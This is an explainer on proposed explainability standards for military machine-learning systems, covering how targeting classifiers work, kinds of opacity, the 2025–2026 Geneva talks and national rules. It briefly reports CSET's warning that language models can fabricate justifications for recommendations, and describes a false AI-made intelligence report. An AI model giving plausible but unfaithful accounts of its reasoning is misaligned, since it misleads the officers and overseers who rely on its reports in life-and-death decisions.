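# Minimum explainability standards for military machine-learning systems

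## Opacity in military machine learning and what counts as an explanation

A minimum explainability standard for military machine learning is a proposed requirement that a system must meet before armed forces rely on it for high-stakes decisions, especially decisions about what to attack. Machine learning means building software from examples instead of written rules. To build software that tells tanks from tractors, developers feed a program thousands of labelled pictures of both and adjust it until its answers match the labels. Software made this way can be very accurate even when its users can't say why it gave a particular answer. A standard would specify how fully someone must be able to explain the software's answers, and to whom.

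Armed forces already use such software on a large scale. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, merges intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day.

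Research on the problem is much older than Maven. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan 2022) traces work on explaining software's conclusions to the mid-1970s, and the current wave to a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2016. Many of the remaining disputes are factual: whether explanations improve their readers' decisions, whether models simple enough to read perform worse, and whether anyone can show that an explanation describes the model accurately and is not merely convincing.

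### From an image to a score

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a walled yard, and software marks one truck in the picture as a mobile missile launcher, with a score of 0.9. The truck may be a launcher or a fuel tanker, and an officer must decide whether to recommend a strike.

The software receives the picture as a table of numbers. A tile of 200 by 200 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 120,000 numbers. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) runs these numbers through a series of layers. In a typical design, the first layer multiplies small patches of pixels by stored numbers called weights and adds up the products, which gives a high value wherever a patch contains, say, a bright edge. The layer then replaces negative sums with zero. Each of the next layers does the same to the previous layer's results, and after dozens of layers a few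 hundred numbers remain. The last layer multiplies each of those by a weight and adds the products into a single number $z$. The formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts $z$ into a score between 0 and 1, so a $z$ of about 2.2 gives a score of 0.9.

Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. The training program scores a labelled picture, measures the error, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and shifts all the weights slightly. After a great many repetitions, the scores mostly agree with the labels. No engineer chooses a weight or writes down what it stands for.

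The weights cannot be read as reasons that an officer could assess, such as "eight wheels and a long tube on the bed", and there may be no weight that means "tube". Each weight multiplies an intermediate result that already blends many pixels, and its effect on the score depends on millions of other weights. Researchers can work out what some parts of a network respond to, but only by separate study. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that anyone with access could print out every weight and every intermediate value. The printout would be a complete record of the calculation, but it would be useless to a reader for all but trivial problems.

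The score is also easy to misread. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the truck is a launcher only if testers have checked, under conditions like those in the field, that about nine in ten objects scored at 0.9 are launchers. When launchers are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the classifier makes few errors on ordinary trucks. Suppose a classifier flags nine in ten launchers and wrongly flags one in a hundred ordinary trucks. In a district with 10 launchers and 10,000 ordinary trucks, it would flag 9 launchers and 100 ordinary trucks, so about one flag in twelve would be right.

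### Where the opacity comes from

A system is opaque, or a "black box", when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell how one led to the other. An officer can face this problem for three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

One source of opacity is the complexity of the model. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, distinguishes systems with too many interacting functions for anyone to read in practice from systems whose learning process prevents even the designer from tracing how training led to a given output. Linking systems together makes them harder to explain. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether anyone could explain the combined output of several linked AI systems, even if each were explainable alone.

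Secrecy can make even a simple system opaque. A ten-line rule is a black box to an officer who lacks the clearance to read it, or whose supplier treats it as a trade secret. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) set out to catalogue military AI in *Stop Saying "AI"* and found that they could discuss some systems only by educated guesswork, because so much of the design is classified or only partly public. More access would remove this kind of opacity but not the other kinds, because even a complete set of a model's weights would not explain its output to the officer.

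Opacity can also come from the user's lack of training. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019), a paper funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, describes coalition decision-makers with no background in information science who must use the outputs of unfamiliar sensors. An engineer might find the same outputs clear. Training is the remedy for this kind of opacity, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in 2025 that operators involved in lethal operations take exams for a formal qualification.

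Opacity also differs from unpredictability, although diplomats and researchers often group the two together. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, *transparency* in international talks covers explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats predictability and understandability as separate properties and gives the example of a drone mapping a tunnel network. Even if the drone is thoroughly reliable, its operators cannot foresee its exact actions, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Wood answers that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and that the useful question is whether people can predict what a system will do given a particular input. People with long experience of a system can sometimes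 do this without being able to explain its behaviour.

### Which systems raise the question

The classifier that scored the truck belongs to the most familiar group, software that detects objects in images or recognises emitters and voices in radar, radio and sound. Maven began with this kind of software. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, the project's founders paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared. The first version reached Somalia in 2017, where special operators found it useless and disconnected it.

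At a later stage, target-ranking software uses detections, intercepted messages and database entries to put candidate targets in order. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. An officer who asks why the truck is fourth on a list is asking a new question, about the value somebody assigned to launchers and which munitions are available. The ranking also inherits any mistake in the score of 0.9. Both the classifier and the ranking program are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend but leave the decision to a person. Wood and colleagues note that such systems go back to the 1970s and that early ones relied on decision trees specialists wrote by hand. Machine learning replaced much of that handwork with training on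 data.

Language models are now part of command software as well. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude as an add-on to Maven that helped coordinate other modules and gave the operator a simpler interface, without recommending targets directly. (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since moved to take all its classified work off Anthropic's models, with a target date of October 2026.) The effect may be larger than the word "interface" suggests, since the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites reports that the Pentagon also used AI in Iran to evaluate whether strikes were legal,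 though the public record does not establish which component did what.

Software that helps write intelligence reports can do harm before any weapon is involved. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, made with AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026 and set plans in motion.

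An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It may use the same kind of classifier as the satellite software, but nobody reviews the individual choice of target during the attack, so people can receive explanations only before launch or after the strike.

Many weapons fit that definition but contain no machine learning. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the emissions of radar stations and jammers. Some anti-tank munitions respond to the vibration, sound or radar return of heavy vehicles, and close-in defences on ships fire at objects based on their speed and heading. Wood, who gives these examples, considers explainability moot for them. That seems right for opacity caused by complexity, because if such a weapon hits the wrong thing, an engineer can name the rule that made it do so. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed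 Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) finds that the line between conventional autonomous weapons and newer AI-powered ones is poorly defined in policy debate and absent from existing treaties.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information a person receives about why a system produced an output or how it behaves in general. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain a system's outputs to a given person for a given purpose. This definition specifies a person and a purpose because information that helps an engineer can confuse a colonel. Official definitions vary, and some are much looser.

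A local explanation covers one output, such as why this truck scored 0.9. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across many inputs, such as which features usually raise the launcher score and in what weather the scores become erratic. Sheh and Monteath call these justification and teaching, respectively, and complain that researchers neglect teaching, although it is the kind that helps people judge how a system will handle new cases.

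Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can follow its actual calculation. A launcher detector of this type might be a points table, with three points for eight wheels, four for a tube longer than eight metres, two for an earth bank around the parking place, and an alert at seven. The measurements that go into the table may themselves come from an opaque model, whose calculation would still need explaining. For an opaque model, the usual recourse is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output.

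Post hoc explanations take several forms. A feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output, often by measuring how the output shifts when that part changes. A saliency map shows these scores as colors over an image, so the truck's bed might be red and the wall blue. Sheh and Monteath point out that such a map shows which parts mattered but not how the model used them. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, for example that the score would have fallen to 0.3 without the tube. Written reasoning, the easiest form to read, is text in which a language model gives steps or reasons before or with its answer. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations.

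That warning reflects the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is central to much of the dispute. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Mohan retells the case of a classifier that recognised pictures of horses by the watermarks and copyright tags they happened to share. "It has a mane and four legs" would have been a plausible but false explanation of its answers. The truck could be a similar case. If most of the launchers in the training pictures stood in walled yards, the classifier may have learned to base its score on the walls. An explanation that mentioned the tube would then reassure the officer without good reason. A faithful explanation that mentioned the wall would look odd, and should stop the strike until someone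 had checked.

Sheh and Monteath argue that an infinite number of explanations will fit any single decision, but only one matches the process that produced it, and the reader may be unable to tell whether they have been given that one. They would accept an explanation chosen because people understand it, even if it doesn't match the process, for a service robot that has taken a strange route down a corridor. But they say people must know the difference for other uses, including correcting faults, predicting the behaviour of critical systems, and accountability. A military targeting system involves all three of these uses.

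### Who needs an explanation, and for what

The law of war determines much of what people working with a targeting system have to decide. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and it prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or approve a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to cancel the strike if the target proves to be civilian. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they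 doubt whether the person is one. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding and reviews its own weapons.

Developers are the first to need explanations. They want to know why the classifier fails on a whole class of pictures, so they need global information and a link back to the training data. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A saliency map would mark the shell, but the developers would also need to know what in the training led to the error, since that may suggest where the next one will occur.

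A tester cares less about how a system works than about the limits within which it is safe to use. Boothby wants testers to reproduce the kinds of data and tasks the system will meet, to work from a complete list of things that can make it malfunction, including enemy hacking and misread instructions, and to establish whether it reliably alerts the operator when something is wrong. He also asks whether good test results are enough, since a system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons. The horse classifier, for example, would have passed any test that used pictures from the same source as its training data.

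A legal review concerns a system's intended circumstances of use rather than individual cases, so the reviewer needs evidence of how the system behaves in those circumstances and a statement of their limits. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set different thresholds for different applications. In his view, a commander who receives a system with stated limits may assume that using it within them is lawful.

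The operator, who here includes the commander who approves an attack, has to assess one truck, perhaps in a few minutes. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), users need explanations to decide whether to act on an output and to justify having acted. Even one user's needs change over time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it, and later wants the reasoning about a particular patient. Much of what the law requires the operator to consider, such as who lives beside the yard, is also outside the model and so isn't reflected in a score of 0.9.

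An investigator examining a strike needs traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version and human decisions led to an outcome. The stored image, the exact model, the record of what the officer saw on the screen and the name of whoever approved the attack all help with this, while a fluent account written afterwards is of little use.

No single document could serve all of these people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) finds that their demands can also conflict, since the formal documentation required for accountability may get in the way of the simplicity that end users want.

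### What the officer could be told

With the truck on the screen, a system and its staff could offer the officer any of the following (the figures are invented):

- The label and the score alone: launcher, 0.9.
- The runners-up, which answer the question "why not something else?": fuel tanker 0.07, crane truck 0.02.
- The test record: of the objects scored near 0.9 in desert imagery, 84% were launchers, and nobody has tested the system on snow.
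- A warning of distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use: this camera angle hardly occurs in the training pictures.
- A saliency map with the truck's bed marked in red.
- A counterfactual: with the tube masked out, the score drops to 0.3.
- The five training pictures most similar to this one, with their labels.
- The points table and this truck's points, if the model is interpretable.
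- A paragraph from a language model on why the object is probably a launcher.
- The sources behind the recommendation and their dates: an image from this morning, a radio intercept from Tuesday, a database entry for the yard last checked nine years ago.

The dates on the list don't explain how the classifier works, but they may matter more than anything else on it. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people. According to Defense One's account of the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the building had once belonged to the military base next door, a fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had missed the change. Defense One infers that Maven let targeting run faster than people could validate it. That is plausible, but the reported finding concerns an outdated record.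 If the record was at fault, even a perfectly faithful explanation of a classifier's calculation would not have exposed the error, though the age of the entry might have alerted someone to it.

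## What governments have written about explainability so far

States have argued over the word "explainable" at UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted "elements of an instrument", which could form the basis of a treaty or a weaker document. One clause set a rudimentary explainability standard. Between December 2025 and September 2026 the chair removed the clause, restored it, and then took out the word "explainable".

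The elements in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) cover only weapons that choose and attack their targets "without intervention by a human operator". This excludes decision-support systems, such as software that scores a truck as a possible target but leaves the decision to an officer, or Maven when it only advises. Even a strict explainability clause would not have applied to these systems.

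### The clause from 2025 to July 2026

A 2025 draft text before the CCW Group of Governmental Experts called on states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch quoted this line in a later statement to the Group. The line probably comes from the version of 12 May 2025, the last full draft before December listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

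The explanation must be for the people responsible for use, so a technical file that only engineers could follow would not satisfy the clause. "Adequately" qualifies all four adjectives, but the clause does not specify how much is adequate. The weapon's effects must be explainable, which on a narrow reading is easier to satisfy than it looks. If an autonomous weapon struck the truck in the walled yard, a commander could explain the effects from the size of the warhead and the position of the truck, without knowing why the classifier took the truck for a launcher.

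The chair's text of 18 December 2025 left the clause out. Its nearest provision is for states to ensure that effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use", for instance by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. An operator with long experience of a system may be able to anticipate its effects without being able to explain them.

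The December text kept the idea of understanding in two other places. It says states should ensure that commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, by testing the weapon realistically and training its users. It also says states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". That requirement is weak on its own, because a screen can be easy to read and show only "launcher, 0.9".

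The chair, In den Bosch, told observers in January 2026 that he had streamlined this part of the text to avoid duplication, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). Some participants replied that language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. Human Rights Watch wanted the whole clause restored because it considers all four properties essential to meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, suggested that if the chair would not restore the four terms to their old place, he could put them beside the provision on understanding capabilities and limitations.

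Explainability reappeared in paragraph 39(c) of the draft report of 7 July 2026, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the Group's documents. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep the paragraph. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes 39(c) as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability "with respect to the operation and functioning" of the weapons. It also describes a requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable".

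If the ICRC's description is accurate, the clause now concerned how the weapon works, which is much closer to what an officer would want to know about the truck, but it had moved from the list of measures that make up human control to a list of precautions over a weapon's life cycle. Human Rights Watch had already objected that the opening words of the December text's life-cycle list gave those precautions less weight than the rest.

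### The September 2026 debate

By the start of September the chair had circulated further suggestions, and delegations were calling the clause 40(c). The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcripts record the debate. Speech-recognition software produced them, and the UN does not treat them as official records. Some words are plainly wrong, and the letters of sub-paragraphs are often missing.

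Mexico welcomed the terms "predictability", "explainability" and "traceability" as a foundation for human control and accountability. Peru wanted the final draft to mention the traceability and explainability of a system's effects. Australia could accept the terms with a qualifier such as "adequately", because in its view a system needs to be explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its use lawful. Singapore agreed with France and Australia and asked the chair to reinstate "adequately" or "sufficiently". Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense but did not mention explainability.

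The qualifier is hard to object to, since no explanation is ever complete, but it leaves most of the work of setting a standard undone. Somebody still has to decide what is adequate for a ship's gun with four seconds to fire and for a strike that a staff has been planning for days.

The United Kingdom's delegate noted that the opening sentence already dealt with predictability and reliability, and suggested that the rest focus on making "performance, behaviour and outputs" explainable to those who make decisions about a system's development and use. This would have been broader than the 2025 wording, since it would have included the officials who buy and approve weapons. It also named outputs, so a commander could not have met the requirement by describing a blast radius.

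The British delegate also thought "traceable" nearly redundant. The delegate argued that in technical usage the word means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the history of its data and the logic behind its outputs, and that this is so close to explainability that the text could refer to explainability alone. The argument works for the logic behind outputs, but not for the life cycle or the data history. An investigator with complete records could trace a strike on the truck from beginning to end and still be unable to explain the score of 0.9.

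The chair's revised draft of 3 September kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable". When he presented it, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he acknowledged that some delegations did not see the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms in the law of war or as having a shared interpretation. He said he had amended the text to clarify what the concepts required in this context.

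He also made a change that drew less attention. The paragraph had required states to ensure that people understood the weapon. He explained that an understanding is difficult to ensure, so the paragraph now required states to ensure only that a weapon "can be understood". A state could meet this requirement even if nobody in the unit understood the weapon.

Delegates' comments that afternoon, recorded in the United Nations transcript, show only part of the wording of the new 39(c). It referred to functioning in an "adequately reliable manner" and still included "traceable". The word "predictable" had moved to the second part of the sentence, where no qualifier applied to it.

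Chile objected that explainability no longer stood on a par with the other three terms. Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the loss, and Stop Killer Robots could not see the reason for it. None of the states made restoring the term a condition of agreement. Chile said in the same speech that it would join a consensus, and Pakistan and Austria went on to defend the words that remained. Peru came closest to bargaining, saying it would want "explainable" reinstated if other states reopened the clause to delete more. Panama took note of the chair's explanation and, as far as the transcript can be trusted, did not want the term back.

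Opponents of the clause were firmer. The United States delegate had "a more fundamental concern" with 39(c) and preferred to delete it, but was willing to try reworking the text. Israel also supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the terms set or how they related to the law of war. Türkiye accepted "adequately reliable" but wanted a similar qualifier for "predictable". Its delegate pointed out that absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for systems that learn, and that the sentence, read literally, might demand a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system, including human operators.

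Israel's complaint about standards was fair, and a speaker for Nottingham University tried to address it with definitions. The speaker proposed defining explainability as "understanding inputs, outputs, behavior, and performance" of a weapon under foreseeable conditions of use, and traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. This helps to separate the two terms, but the definition of explainability doesn't specify who must understand the weapon or how anyone would check that they do. The abandoned 2025 clause was better here because it at least specified an audience.

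The United States also wanted paragraphs 39 to 41 to state their purpose, which it took to be compliance with the law of war. Pakistan and Ireland were open to this. Switzerland was willing to study such wording but thought states should be able to go further than the law where a measure is useful for other reasons. This matters for explainability because, if compliance is the only purpose, a state can argue that it need not provide an explanation once testing has shown that a weapon strikes lawful targets. An explanation may still be needed after such tests if the purpose also includes finding faults.

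In September 2026 states were much closer to agreeing that weapons must be tested than that someone must be able to explain them, although the same paragraph covered both. Their disagreements about testing were over how to do it. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted tests to include realistic simulations, the UK wanted simulations only when necessary, and Russia proposed a simpler sentence.

### The final report and the Review Conference

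The chair set 39(c) aside for further work, and the Group reached consensus on the whole text during the night of Friday 4 September, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). Another automatic United Nations transcript records how Türkiye interpreted the text before the Group adopted it without a vote. Türkiye said that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. Outsiders would need some of that material to check an explanation against the model.

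In den Bosch presented the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, to a preparatory meeting the following week, after 30 days of formal sessions over three years. According to the transcript of that meeting, from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the life-cycle measures rested on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood". He used none of the four adjectives, which is consistent with the deletion of "explainable" the day before adoption. But his summary doesn't prove what the adopted clause contains, including whether "predictable" and "traceable" remained. Austria complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute.

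The text has no legal force of its own, whatever its final wording. The measures in that part are ones states "should" take, and the Group's mandate was to formulate elements without prejudging the nature of any instrument. The Group recommended that the convention's Review Conference in November consider and endorse those elements.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Military powers including the United States and Russia opposed the mandate and prevented it, although Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The states instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be legally binding. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of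 a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Jurist's report does not mention an endorsement of the September elements, so it is unclear whether the conference endorsed them. The experts could still restore the word "explainable" or remove more of the text.

### National and alliance rules

While that work continues, armed forces follow their own governments' rules, and NATO members also have the alliance's principles. The table compares what five texts require for military systems.

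| Text | Who must understand what | Whether it binds | Test or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle, 2020 | Relevant personnel: the technology, its development and its methods of operation | Pentagon policy, not statute | "Appropriate" understanding, with no measure |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Trained operators: the interface. Relevant personnel: the technologies and data sources | Binding inside the Pentagon | Realistic tests of the weapon, no threshold for explanations |
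| NATO principle of explainability and traceability, 2021 | No person specified; applications must be "appropriately understandable" | Political commitment | Review and validation by NATO or its members, no threshold |
| UK JSP 936, 2024 | Relevant individuals: systems and their outputs | Binding inside the Ministry of Defence | "Appropriately" understood, with no general measure |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Nobody, for exclusively military systems | Binding law that excludes them | None for them |

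In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed that "technical experts" should have an appropriate understanding of the Pentagon's AI. When the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles in February 2020, it broadened the phrase to "relevant personnel", which can include commanders. These people must understand the technology in general, along with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Good manuals and a training course might satisfy the principle without giving the officer looking at the truck an explanation of its score.

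Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires a weapon's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The unusual phrase "explainable by" makes the personnel responsible for giving the explanation, so a weapon could fail the requirement because no one in its unit was competent to explain it.

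The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review many of these weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. It also requires the Pentagon's digital and AI office to write testable requirements for the ethical principles, which suggests that its drafters did not consider the principles testable as they stood. Because the directive covers weapon systems, it does not clearly apply to a stand-alone program that ranks targets for a headquarters, the kind of system that now produces target lists on a large scale.

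In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that prioritized speed, and a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, followed in June. The strategy set a target of deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release and created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policy rather than statute, so the board appears to have authority to waive them, though this does not mean it has waived either one.

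The deployment target may matter more in practice than the waivers. It would leave at most a month to find out when a new language model's stated reasons are reliable, and installing the model on classified networks would take up part of that month. The work would start again after another release, because results for one model may not hold for its successor.

Among the five texts, only NATO's principle has "explainability" in its name, and it requires the least. The allies agreed in October 2021 that AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures. The principle does not specify who must be able to understand them, so an application that its manufacturer understood but its operators did not could arguably comply.

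British policy requires more. Under a principle the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", and designers must build in mechanisms that make this possible. JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI, instructs staff on how to apply the ministry's principles and requires each major part of the organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Britain's proposal in Geneva, which also referred to outputs, was consistent with its domestic rules.

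The 2022 policy also comes closer than the other texts to setting a threshold. It acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and requires that people be able to audit either the systems or their outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is formally accountable. A ministry can apply that rule, which allows thorough checks of outputs to replace an explanation of the model. Its weakness is that it relies on one person's satisfaction, and an official can be satisfied by an explanation that is plausible but false.

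The EU's AI Act has firmer language than any of these. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and people affected by certain decisions can claim an explanation of the part that AI played. But Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies or operates them. The exclusion depends on use, so the Act could apply to an army's image classifier if a police force took it over. The preamble justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in military activities. The Geneva talks are part of that framework, and their chair removed "explainable" from the draft in September 2026.

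## The case for a binding minimum of explanation

Most supporters of an explainability requirement argue that the law of war already implies one, so the word "explainable" in the Geneva text would only have made an existing duty explicit. The ICRC took this position in August 2026, when it told states that paragraph 39(c), together with a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, would implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

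The demand for a minimum of explanation is older than the Geneva drafts. Holland Michel's 2020 study started from the idea that AI should do what people expect and "must do so for intelligible reasons". *Mystery Machines*, a press release from UNIDIR, the UN institute that published the study, acknowledged that it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a threshold of understandability. Supporters have since explained why a threshold should exist much more fully than they have explained where it should lie.

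### From verification to explanation

The argument starts from the duty under the First Additional Protocol to do everything feasible to verify a target. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. An officer with two hours and a spare drone must therefore do more to verify that a truck in a walled yard is a lawful target than one with two minutes and no drone.

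In cases of doubt, Article 52 of the Protocol extends the presumption of civilian status from people to objects that normally serve civilian purposes. A fuel tanker arguably qualifies and a missile launcher does not, so whether the presumption applies depends heavily on how the object is identified. According to the ICRC's December 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an attacker in doubt must assess whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack".

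The law judges that assessment by the information reasonably available from all sources at the time, not by hindsight. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a law article on opaque AI in weapons, explains that people who acted rationally and in good faith do not break the law by being wrong, as long as they considered everything they should have, including the characteristics of the weapons they chose.

A score of 0.9 alone contributes little to such an assessment, because the officer cannot check whether the tube or the wall produced it. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports that the ICRC adviser Neil Davison said at a conference panel that software supplies only a technical proxy for a legal judgement. Detecting the shape of a tank does not establish whether it is lawful to attack that tank at that moment. Supporters conclude that an officer who approves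 a strike based on the score alone has verified nothing.

That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the officer must have an explanation. Suppose a drone passes over the yard an hour later and films a crew raising a missile on the truck's bed. The officer has now verified the target while knowing nothing about the classifier, because its score served as a tip about where to look. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, recommends much the same procedure, in which users must not rely on a decision-support system as the sole basis for a legal assessment and must cross-check its outputs against all other reasonably available intelligence. An officer who does this well can meet the duty to verify without an explanation of the score.

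Supporters can still defend much of the argument, because a cross-check is useful only if it is independent. If a second program also labels the truck a launcher, but used the first program's label as an input, the officer mistakes one piece of evidence for two. The ICRC warns that when several decision-support systems feed one another, an error in one can spread through the whole planning process. To notice this, the officer needs to know which sources went into each output, but not how the classifier weighed its pixels.

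Some outputs are also much harder to cross-check than the identification of the truck, which makes the case for an explanation stronger. The ICRC notes that in some states, software helps to estimate how many civilians an attack will kill, and commanders use the estimate when they judge proportionality. Drone footage cannot confirm that estimate before the attack. A commander who doubts an estimate of two deaths can make an independent estimate or examine the assumptions behind the first, such as how many people live beside the yard, how old the census is, and whether the calculation was for noon or midnight.

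A more modest rule, which survives these objections, would require the officer to have either independent evidence that would justify the strike without the score or enough explanation to assess the score. Existing law may not guarantee even that, because of the phrase "reasonably available". If the supplier built a system that gives no explanation, none was available, and an officer who struck without one may have done everything feasible. A state could thus lower the standard for its commanders by buying opaque software. This is perhaps the best reason for a separate rule for the people who design and buy systems, since they decide what will be available to the officer.

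### Weapons that choose their own targets

Nobody can cross-check a target that an autonomous weapon selects after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reasons that users must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. In its view, users who cannot understand, predict or explain the weapon's output cannot make that judgment, and launching it would be "tantamount to blind firing".

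Two prohibitions could then apply. One covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that in normal or expected use, users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The other covers particular attacks, and a commander could break it by activating an otherwise lawful weapon without knowing what else in the area might set it off.

The ICRC wants users to have fairly practical knowledge, including how the sensors work, the target profile (the general pattern that triggers a strike), the risk of malfunction, and how the weapon is likely to respond to enemy deception. In the paper's example, a weapon meant to strike utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers might also strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A commander who knew that the profile was just the outline of a truck would see the danger without examining the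 model's weights. A speaker for Article 36, a group campaigning to ban weapons that their operators cannot effectively understand, likewise said in an interview that commanders need to know what falls within the target profile but do not need to be programmers.

The ICRC's argument relies mostly on the word "predict". If thorough tests established what a weapon would hit in a given desert, its user could largely predict its effects there, even with no explanation of its calculations. The best answer in the ICRC's paper is an analogy with guided bombs, which suggests that knowing how a weapon works helps most against tricks that nobody has tested. A commander who knows that a bomb steers by GPS can foresee trouble when the enemy fakes GPS signals, and one who knows that it follows a laser can foresee trouble with smoke. A commander who knew only the bomb's hit rate on a test range would foresee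 neither problem unless the testers had tried fake signals and smoke.

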